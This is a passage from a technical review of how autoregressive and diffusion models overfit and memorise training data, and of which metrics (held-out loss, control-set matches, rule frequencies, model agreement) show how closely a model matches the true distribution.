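| Replace 15% of input tokens with random tokens | 3.841 | 28 |
| Mask 15% of input tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
| Reverse half of the texts | 3.910 | 32 |
| Predict up to five tokens ahead, but usually the next one | 3.870 | 60 |
| Move a middle section to the end in half of the texts | 3.947 | 16 |

Moving a section did not delay overfitting, even though choosing the section at random produced many versions of each text. Chen and colleagues suggest that the rearranged texts were too unlike the normal text used for testing. Another possible reason is that most tokens still followed the same few tokens. If so, the number of versions matters less than whether they change the nearby context of each prediction.

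### Whether stronger regularisation closes the gap

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found a similar advantage for diffusion in larger models. Most had a billion parameters and trained on 96 billion tokens, counting repetitions. When no data was repeated, the autoregressive model did better on standard language tests. When the models trained repeatedly on the same 0.5 to 1.5 billion tokens, the diffusion model eventually overtook the autoregressive one. A diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well as an autoregressive model trained on 1.5 billion.

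Diffusion models did overfit in runs of up to 1,000 passes. Overfitting began sooner in larger models and later with more data, as copying did in the parity study.

The two teams' comparisons are open to dispute. In a blog post, Ni (2025) argued that a concurrent study of the same question had methodological problems that might have led to wrong conclusions. In their later paper, Ni and colleagues warn against relying on held-out loss. The loss of one of their autoregressive models rose because the model became overconfident, even though it kept getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

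A more serious objection is that the comparisons may have used too little regularisation, meaning methods that discourage overfitting. Their weight decay of 0.1 is a common setting but may be too low for hundreds of passes over the same text. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. They also tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

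| Model | Average accuracy on six language tests |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive, usual settings | 46.8% |
| Autoregressive, with randomly masked input | 48.0% |
| Diffusion, usual settings | 48.1% |
| Autoregressive, weight decay of 0.5 | 50.0% |
| Autoregressive, 10% dropout | 51.3% |

Gao and colleagues found that masking the input gave the autoregressive model almost all of the diffusion model's advantage. Ni and colleagues found that masking helped but left a large gap, and Prabhudesai and colleagues found no improvement at all. Differences in how they masked the input may explain part of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues drew a new masking rate for every text, as diffusion training does, whereas Ni and colleagues kept the rate fixed during each run.

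The two best models in the table had extra regularisation, but the diffusion model did not. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two families more fairly by strengthening the weight decay in both. These are the held-out losses for models with 257 million parameters trained on 100 million unique tokens.

| Weight decay | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
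|---|---|---|
| Usual (0.1) | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

Stronger weight decay helped both models and removed the diffusion model's advantage. The remaining difference of 0.06 in loss does not show that the autoregressive model was better, because the diffusion loss is only an upper bound on the model's true loss. Xu and colleagues also tuned the weight decay for the autoregressive model and reused it for diffusion. The losses were similarly close at two other model sizes.

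Varied inputs still helped a little. Adding a second training loss on masked text improved strongly regularised autoregressive models by 0.006 to about 0.03, and larger models gained more. Most of the original gap in overfitting therefore came from weak regularisation, at least in these experiments.

The same may be partly true of copying, since higher weight decay also delayed copying in the autoregressive parity model. But two models with the same held-out loss can copy at different rates. Researchers would have to count copies from models like those of Xu and colleagues to find out whether regularisation removes the difference in copying.

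### A matched pair of story models

In *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Vicentino (2026) trained one model of each kind on 50 million tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Both had 12 layers of the same width and trained for 20,000 steps, or about 6.6 passes over the data. The diffusion model had 163 million parameters and the autoregressive model had 124 million.

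The autoregressive model's held-out loss reached its lowest value, 1.589, at step 14,000. By the end of training it had risen to 1.622, while the diffusion model's loss was still falling. This agrees with the larger studies, but the experiment used only one run per model and a weight decay of 0.01, a tenth of the value that Xu and colleagues found too weak.

Vicentino also generated 1,000 samples from each model and compared their first five words. Only 3.3% of the autoregressive model's openings were unique, compared with 93.4% of the diffusion model's. The autoregressive model began 99.8% of its samples with "Once".

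The models used different decoding, which could account for much of this gap. For the autoregressive model, Vicentino set the temperature to 0.8 and used nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach a combined probability of 90%. Suppose a model gives "Once" a probability of 85%, "One" 10%, and five other words 1% each. The lower temperature raises "Once" to 92%. Since this exceeds 90%, nucleus sampling removes every other word, and all the samples begin with "Once".

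The diffusion model's decoding settings encouraged variety instead. Its temperature started at 1.2 and fell to 0.5, and a repetition penalty made it less likely to reuse words. Without a run that uses the same decoding settings for both models, we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the type of model.

Where in a story each sample starts may also matter. One of the diffusion samples that Vicentino prints contains some dialogue followed by "Once upon a time", as you would expect if the training program cut the text into blocks that often started in the middle of a story. In that case, the diffusion model may have generated typical blocks while the autoregressive model generated the beginnings of stories.

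Apart from their openings, the two sets of samples were about equally diverse. Distinct pairs of words made up 27.5% of all word pairs in the autoregressive samples and 29.7% in the diffusion samples. For sequences of four words, the shares were 70.1% and 69.0%, respectively.

Even the difference in openings is not evidence of copying. Many real stories begin with the same few words, so a perfect model would repeat them too. If the share of unique openings among real stories were far below 93.4%, the diffusion model's variety would be an error. Comparing both models with 1,000 held-out stories would show which was closer to the data.

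### Exact recall in language models

Luo and colleagues measured copying more directly. They trained an autoregressive model and a masked diffusion model, each with 1.1 billion parameters, on the same data with the same computing budget. They then trained both for one pass over a collection of company emails. To test recall, they gave each model the text before an email address or phone number and checked whether it could produce the address or number exactly. They counted an address or number as recalled if repeated attempts would probably reproduce it.

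| Model | Email addresses recalled, out of 3,000 | Phone numbers recalled, out of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, 1.1 billion parameters | 213 | 5 |
| Diffusion, 1.1 billion, all tokens in one step | 0 | 0 |
| Diffusion, 1.1 billion, one token per step | 16 | 0 |
| Diffusion (LLaDA), 8 billion, all tokens in one step | 9 | 7 |
| Diffusion (LLaDA), 8 billion, one token per step | 179 | 23 |

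The number of steps made a large difference, as their theorem about smaller steps predicts. When the model fills in several tokens in the same step, it cannot use any of them to predict the others. Suppose that two tokens are missing, and the model has a 60% chance of getting each one right from the existing text alone. Filling in both at once succeeds 36% of the time. If having the correct first token raises the chance of getting the second right to 95%, filling them in one at a time succeeds 57% of the time.

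Luo and colleagues also tested the effect on 200 partly masked training passages, and exact recall usually became more likely as the number of steps increased. They had selected passages the model could already recall at least occasionally, so the result may not apply to weakly memorised text.

The number of tokens filled in at each step does not explain the difference in recall between the two 1.1-billion-parameter models. Even when the diffusion model filled in one token at a time, it recalled 16 email addresses, compared with 213 for the autoregressive model.

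However, the test suits autoregressive models, which are trained to continue a text from its beginning. A diffusion model is rarely trained on examples in which all the early tokens are visible and all the later ones are hidden. The models also trained for equally long, and because diffusion models learn more slowly from each pass, the diffusion model might have recalled more after further training.

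Some of the recalled addresses may have been good guesses rather than memories, because work addresses often follow a pattern based on a person's name. To show that their method detects memorisation, Luo and colleagues compared the company emails with a separate collection of spam. The two collections differ in many ways, so a random held-out part of the company emails would have been a better control.

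LLaDA recalled nearly as many email addresses as the much smaller autoregressive model, and more phone numbers. It had also processed about 150 times as many tokens before training on the emails. A diffusion language model can therefore recall a good deal of its training data if it is large enough and trains for long enough.

A small training set can also cause a diffusion language model to memorise. Pham, Zaki and colleagues (2026), in *Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data*, studied models that replace tokens with random words instead of masks. They corrupted some of the words in a text and measured how many each model restored. Models with little training data restored training texts perfectly but failed on unseen ones. With more data, the restoration rates for training and unseen texts converged, though larger models needed more data for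 this to happen. Pham and colleagues note that a model that can restore a damaged text would not necessarily generate it from noise.

### Detecting training images

*Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) compares how well membership inference can detect the training images of autoregressive and diffusion models. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of held-out images, the test correctly flagged up to 94.57% of the training images for autoregressive models, compared with 6.38% for diffusion models. The original conference paper gave 86.38% for the autoregressive models, before the researchers corrected an error in their evaluation.

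Random guessing would flag 1% of the training images, so both kinds of model respond differently to images they were trained on. The difference between the two families is large, but it depends partly on how strong the test is. Existing tests designed for language models flagged at most 16.68% of the training images for the same kinds of autoregressive model. A better test for diffusion models might also raise their figure.

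The researchers compared models with similar image quality, but the models may have differed in size or training length. Autoregressive models also provide a separate prediction for each token, so tests can use more information.

As with the critical scale described earlier, detecting a known training image does not show that the model would generate it. Kowalczuk and colleagues therefore also looked for reproduced training images by giving autoregressive models part of an image to complete. The largest model, VAR-d30, reproduced 698 training images in 5,000 attempts. This is about 0.05% of the roughly 1.28 million images in its training set, although more attempts might have found others.

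Two other autoregressive models reproduced far fewer images. RAR, which trains on tokens in random orders, reproduced 36, and MAR, which predicts masked tokens and uses a small diffusion model to generate them, reproduced 5. This ranking would be expected if varied prediction tasks delay memorisation, but the models differ in too many other ways for the ranking to confirm this.

For diffusion models, Kowalczuk and colleagues cite an earlier study that generated 175 million images and found 50 memorised ones. The two searches are not equivalent, because the diffusion models in that study started from a text description or category, while the autoregressive models received part of the training image.

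### Where the contrast holds and where it reverses

The table shows how well each comparison isolates the type of model.

| Study | What it compared | Main difference besides model type |
|---|---|---|
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | Held-out loss | None in size or data, but weak regularisation |
| Xu and colleagues | Held-out loss | Weight decay chosen for the autoregressive model |
| Vicentino | Held-out loss and diversity | Decoding, and 32% more parameters for diffusion |
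| Luo and colleagues | Exact recall | A test format that suits autoregressive models |
| Kowalczuk and colleagues | Detection of training images | Separate tests, and no strict match in size or training |

The contrast between autoregressive and diffusion models is well supported when both are trained with common settings for the same number of passes. Under these conditions, autoregressive text models overfit sooner, and the matched pair of models from Luo and colleagues suggests that they also recall more of their training data. The parity study, which counted copies of whole samples, supports the same conclusion. The evidence from images is consistent with this but less well controlled, and the difference in story openings provides little evidence about copying.

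It is less clear whether the contrast would hold if researchers chose the best regularisation for each family. Strong weight decay removed the difference in held-out loss, so it might also reduce the difference in copying.

In a few cases the contrast reverses. On the construction tasks of Nagarajan and colleagues, a masked diffusion model copied slightly more than an autoregressive model of similar size. LLaDA recalled more phone numbers than the smaller autoregressive model, though its size and longer training could explain this. Model type alone therefore does not determine which model copies more, and a diffusion model trained on a small dataset should still be checked directly for copies.

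## What a memorisation rate says about matching the distribution

The output of DiT-S, the diffusion model in the puzzle study, overlapped about equally with the training set and the control set. Wang and colleagues concluded from this that its memorisation was benign and that the model was approaching the true distribution. The equal rates support the first conclusion but not the second. A model that matches the true distribution has equal rates on average, but so does any model whose output doesn't depend on which samples it trained on, however bad that output is.

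A model could generate new puzzles that all follow the same rule, one of the 35 training rules. The training and control sets contain the same number of puzzles with that rule, so the two rates would agree even though the model generates none that follow the other 34.

A model that generates random bits instead of parity strings also passes. Half of its three-bit groups are valid by chance, and these occur in both sets, but its whole strings almost never occur in either. Wang, Finn and Liu give the expected rate for random strings as 4,096/2³⁶, or about 0.000006%.

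In the third case, a model overproduces common parts. In an earlier example, a model produced a common pattern 90% of the time instead of 50%, and its output matched both sets at a rate of 90%.

Equal rates do not even show that a model is getting closer to the true distribution, because an untrained model that produces noise also has equal rates. GPT2-M's two rates agreed for the first 250,000 steps, a quarter of its training, so by this standard it would also count as approaching the true distribution during that period.

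### Measuring the distance

The total variation distance between the true distribution p and a model's distribution q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of outcomes A:

TV(p, q) = max |p(A) − q(A)| = ½ Σₓ |p(x) − q(x)|

The total variation distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common. It is at least as large as the difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of outcomes, so finding one set where those probabilities differ is enough to prove a mismatch.

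Suppose that 35 rules are equally likely and a model never generates a puzzle that follows one particular rule. If A is the set of puzzles that follow the missing rule, then p(A) is at least 1/35 and q(A) is zero. The distance is therefore at least 1/35, or about 2.9%, whatever the memorisation rates are. The three models above are much further away, with distances of at least 97% for the model with one rule, 99.98% for the random bits and 40% for the model with the common pattern.

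The share of invalid samples also gives a lower bound on a model's distance from the true distribution, which contains only valid samples. In the puzzle study, 70.9% of the puzzles from SiT-S, the best diffusion model, followed one rule in all three rows. The other 29.1% were invalid, so the model's distance from the true distribution was at least 29.1%. For GPT2-M, the distance was at least 65.4%. Neither model matched the true distribution, though SiT-S may have been closer.

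### Rules that the puzzle models rarely generated

The consistent puzzles were also unevenly spread over the rules. The diffusion models rarely generated consistent puzzles for logical rules over shape, size or colour, such as XOR for shape. There are nine such rules (AND, OR and XOR for each attribute), and training left out only five rules in total, so it included at least four of the nine. A model that never generated these four would be at least 4/35, or 11%, from the true distribution.

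The autoregressive models generated these logical rules more often but failed badly on rules about the number and position of objects. They rarely produced puzzles in which each row had, say, three objects, then four, then five. They also did worse than the diffusion models on progressions and arithmetic with attribute values.

GPT-2's failures on number and position may occur partly because it draws shape, size and colour separately, and these draws can conflict about whether a position is empty. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation. Mamba, the other autoregressive model, also draws these attributes separately.

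The control-set comparison could not have revealed any of these failures, because a model that leaves out a rule loses possible matches with both the training set and the control set.

### Which distribution is the true one?

Neither kind of model generated consistent puzzles with held-out rules. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the target distribution. In the distribution that produced the training puzzles, the held-out rules have zero probability, so a perfect model would not generate them. If the target is an equal mixture of all 40 rules, a model that leaves out the five held-out rules misses 5/40, or 12.5%, of the probability.

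No model can match both targets, because they differ by 12.5%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a finite training set does not determine the true distribution. A person who saw "constant shape" and "constant size" might reasonably also expect "constant colour", but the data would fit a world without that rule equally well. Generating held-out rules therefore tests extrapolation, and a model can fail that test while matching its training distribution perfectly.

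The choice of target also affects the control set. If the control set contains puzzles with held-out rules, it comes from a different source than the training set, so the argument for equal rates no longer applies exactly.

### Four further measurements

**Validity** is the share of generated samples that obey the rule. It detects noise and mistakes, but not missing rules or copying. The test can also accept samples that fall outside the true distribution. For example, a puzzle with constant shape and constant colour would pass the consistency test, but Wang and colleagues' program avoided second rules, so it would never have generated that puzzle.

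**The frequency of each rule** shows which rules a model neglects or overproduces. If 35 rules are equally likely, a correct model has only a 5% chance of missing a given rule in about 100 puzzles, so a few hundred puzzles are enough to find a rule that the model never generates. Small differences are harder to measure. With 2,048 puzzles, random variation alone produces an apparent total variation distance of about 5% across the rules, so it is better to test each rule separately, using the test for over-represented regions described earlier. Rule frequencies do not reveal errors within a rule, such as putting only one object in every panel.

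A third measurement is **how much of the valid set the model can generate**. For small units, one can list the valid patterns and check which ones appear. For large units, repeated outputs give a rough indication. If a model chooses evenly among M strings, n samples should contain about n²/2M identical pairs. A perfect model of the parity strings with groups of three chooses among 16.8 million strings, so 10,000 samples should contain about three pairs. A model that can generate only a quarter of these strings should produce about 12. Small omissions are very hard to detect this way, because leaving out one of 35 equally likely rules raises the expected number of pairs by only 3%.

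Image models can generate similar images repeatedly without copying their training data. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, calls a generated image "spurious" if it is close to other generated images but far from every training image. On four image datasets, spurious images were most common at training-set sizes between those that led to copying and those that led to generalisation. A search for copies would count these images as new, although the model was producing them too often.

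**Held-out loss** measures how well a model predicts new samples from the true distribution. For an autoregressive model, it splits in the same way as the training loss, into the entropy of the true distribution and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q). If the entropy is known, subtracting it gives the divergence, and a standard result called Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation distance:

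TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL(p‖q)/2)

This is the only one of the four measurements that can show a model is close to the true distribution, since the other three can only show that it is far from it.

A serious fault can raise the loss only slightly. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) gives the example of a model that produces noise 99% of the time and good samples 1% of the time. Mixing in the noise divides the probability of each good sample by at most 100, so the loss rises by at most log 100, or 4.6 per sample. For a small colour photograph with 3,072 values, that is only 0.0015 per value. A validity check would find the fault immediately. Conversely, a lookup table of training images produces convincing pictures but has a poor average likelihood on unseen images, as *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) points out.

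An average loss over all rules can also hide a rule that the model rarely produces. If a model gives one of 35 rules a probability of 0.1% instead of 2.9% and is otherwise perfect, its average loss rises by only 0.07 per puzzle. On puzzles with that rule, the loss rises by about 3.4, so researchers should calculate the loss for each rule separately.

For diffusion models, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, derive a bound from the denoising error:

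KL(p‖q) ≤ ∫₀^∞ [L(σ) − L*(σ)] σ⁻³ dσ

Here L(σ) is the model's average squared error on noisy samples from the true distribution, and L*(σ) is the lowest error any denoiser could achieve. We can calculate L*(σ) for parity strings from the rule, but we don't know it for photographs. For photographs, we can therefore use the held-out denoising loss to rank models, but not to measure how far they are from the lowest possible error.

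### Why a low held-out loss is not enough

Held-out loss can improve while a model becomes more dependent on its training samples. Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, trained diffusion models on separate sets of 1,024 small portraits and generated images from the same starting noise. At first, the images from different models became more alike. Then, while the held-out loss was still falling, they began to diverge, and some came to resemble their own model's training images. By the ratio rule, fewer than 0.1% of the images were copies at any stage.

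Garnier-Brun and colleagues explain this with synthetic sequences for which they could calculate the ideal denoiser. They split the loss into two parts. One measures how far the model's prediction is from the ideal one. The other depends on how much the prediction leans towards the actual clean sample beyond what the noisy input justifies. For new samples, the second part averages zero, because the noisy input is the model's only information about the clean sample. For training samples, the model can lower the loss through this part by memorising. It can therefore improve its predictions for new samples while growing more biased towards its training samples.

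Stopping at the lowest held-out loss can therefore be too late for someone who wants to avoid any bias towards the training data. The gap between the training and held-out losses is a better signal because it includes the second part. For the same reason, held-out loss and the control-set comparison cannot replace each other.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher trains an autoregressive model on 4,096 parity strings with groups of three bits and uses it to generate 10,000 strings. Suppose also that the model has learned the rule perfectly, except that the first group is +1, +1, +1 half of the time instead of a quarter. The other three valid patterns share the remaining half equally. The table shows the expected results.

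| Measurement | Perfect model | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Strings that match the training set | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Strings that match the control set | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Groups that match either set | 100% | 100% |
| Valid strings | 100% | 100% |
| Pairs of identical strings | 3 | 4 |
| Strings that begin +1, +1, +1 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Held-out loss per string | 16.64 | 16.77 |

The model passes the control test for both strings and groups. Comparing it with fresh samples doesn't distinguish it from a perfect model, which would match the training set just as often. All of its strings are valid, and one extra pair of identical strings could easily be due to chance.

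The frequency of the first pattern reveals the fault and shows that the total variation distance is at least 25%. The held-out loss is 0.13 above the entropy, so by Pinsker's inequality the distance is at most about 25.6%. But a researcher who did not know the entropy would have no reason to suspect a loss of 16.77, and one who did not count the patterns in the first group might never find the fault.

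### Training two models on separate halves

Kadkhodaie and colleagues test whether a diffusion model's output depends on its training set by training two models on sets of images with no overlap and giving both the same starting noise. With a deterministic sampler, each model produces exactly one image from a given starting noise, so the researchers can compare the models image by image.

Each training set contained between 1 and 100,000 portraits from CelebA. With up to 100 images, each model reproduced images from its own set. With 1,000, the outputs resembled training images but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two models produced nearly identical portraits that no longer resembled their closest training images.

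Matching outputs from two models trained on different samples are stronger evidence against memorisation than a low copying rate, because even a slight dependence on the training set can make the outputs differ. But Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation as low variance, meaning that the model changes little when the training set changes. This definition leaves out bias, the error that remains however the training samples are chosen, so two models that ignored their training data and produced the same noise would satisfy it.

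Agreement may also require very little learning. In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) trained networks on two separate sets of 30,000 portraits and compared the results with a linear model that uses only the mean and covariance of the data. The linear model produced nearly identical images for the two sets, and these looked similar to the networks' images. When they split the data so that the means or variances differed, the networks agreed much less. Shared means and covariances therefore explain much of the agreement, though the networks also learned finer details.

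For parity strings with groups of three or more, these statistics contain no information about the rule, since no two bits are correlated. Two linear models trained on separate halves of the data would turn the same noise into nearly the same string, but with groups of three, only one string in 4,096 would be valid after rounding.

Hunt and colleagues built patchwise denoisers, which use only local information, from separate halves of several image datasets. These denoisers also produced nearly identical images from the same noise. Such a denoiser has no direct way to make distant parts of a puzzle follow the same rule.

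### Agreement before recovery

In *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, Maillard and Goldt (2026) calculate how agreement between two models relates to what they have learned. Their data come from a d-dimensional normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction except u, where it is 1 + β. The direction u represents a hidden factor that affects many variables at once, such as the lighting in a photograph.

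Each of two linear models estimates the covariance from its own n samples and uses it to turn noise into new samples. The researchers then calculate two kinds of agreement. The first, q, is the average similarity of the two models' outputs from the same noise. The second, Q, is the similarity of the directions that the models identify as the most important. When n and d are large, Q is zero until n/d exceeds 1/β². After that,

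Q = (β²γ − 1) / (β(1 + βγ)), where γ = n/d

The outputs can agree well before this happens, because u is only one of many directions and hardly affects the average similarity. The table gives the values for β = 0.5, without the regularisation that Maillard and Goldt also consider.

| Samples per dimension | Agreement of outputs, q | Agreement on the hidden factor, Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0 |
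| 3 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.94 |

With three samples per dimension, the two models' outputs are already very similar, but neither model has learned the hidden factor. For β = 4, the order is reversed: the models start to agree on the factor before their outputs become similar, with only one sample for every 16 dimensions.

The two measures correspond to different distances from the true distribution. A high q means a low Kullback–Leibler divergence per dimension, while a high Q means the model is accurate even in the direction where it matches the true distribution least well.

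In photographs, a few broad patterns of light and dark account for most of the variation. Models agree on these almost immediately, so Maillard and Goldt corrected Q for this effect. In diffusion models trained on CelebA, the corrected measure rose sharply at a particular dataset size, while q increased gradually. As a check, they scrambled the portraits to keep the broad patterns but destroy other correlations. The corrected measure for linear models then stayed near zero, but q did not change.

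Maillard and Goldt also warn that two models can agree because they leave out the same parts of the data. This is a particular concern for the puzzles, because two diffusion models trained on separate halves of the data might both avoid XOR rules and agree closely on everything else. Their agreement would then be evidence of a shared bias as much as of shared learning.

The calculation does not cover autoregressive models, and Maillard and Goldt describe that extension as an open question. An autoregressive model has no starting noise to hold fixed, but one could instead give two such models the same contexts and compare their next-token probabilities.

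### New samples that are still wrong

Marion and Wu argue that researchers now largely understand why large diffusion models do not copy: the time before copying begins grows with the size of the dataset, and training usually stops before then. They think research should turn to what models learn before copying begins, and how they come to produce good new samples.

Marion and Wu's experiments on CIFAR-10 show that common measures of image quality do not separate these questions either. They compared generated images with both training and test images, using the Fréchet Inception Distance and a similar measure. The distances to the two sets stayed almost the same even as the model went from generating new images to copying. The training and test images are so similar as collections that anything close to one is also close to the other. They therefore consider finding a measure of both novelty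 and fidelity an open problem.

*Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* measures dependence more precisely with model information, the quantity I in its bound on the memorisation rate. If we train many models on different random datasets and draw one sample from a model chosen at random, model information is how much that sample reveals, on average, about which model produced it. It is zero if all the models have the same output distribution and high if each one copies its own training set. The researchers estimate it with only four models per combination of model size and dataset size.

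Like the test with separate halves, model information measures variance, not bias. The paper splits a model's error into the error of the average model and the spread of individual models around that average, and model information depends only on the spread. A set of models that all produced the same noise would have zero model information.

In practice, dependence and quality can still be related. In experiments with models trained on 10 to 100,000 ImageNet images, the images generated just above the dataset size at which copying stopped were new but blurred, with a high Fréchet Inception Distance. With more data, the images improved as the part of model information that depends on dataset size fell. But the total measured value levelled off while image quality was still improving, partly because models trained on the same data also differ from one another by chance.
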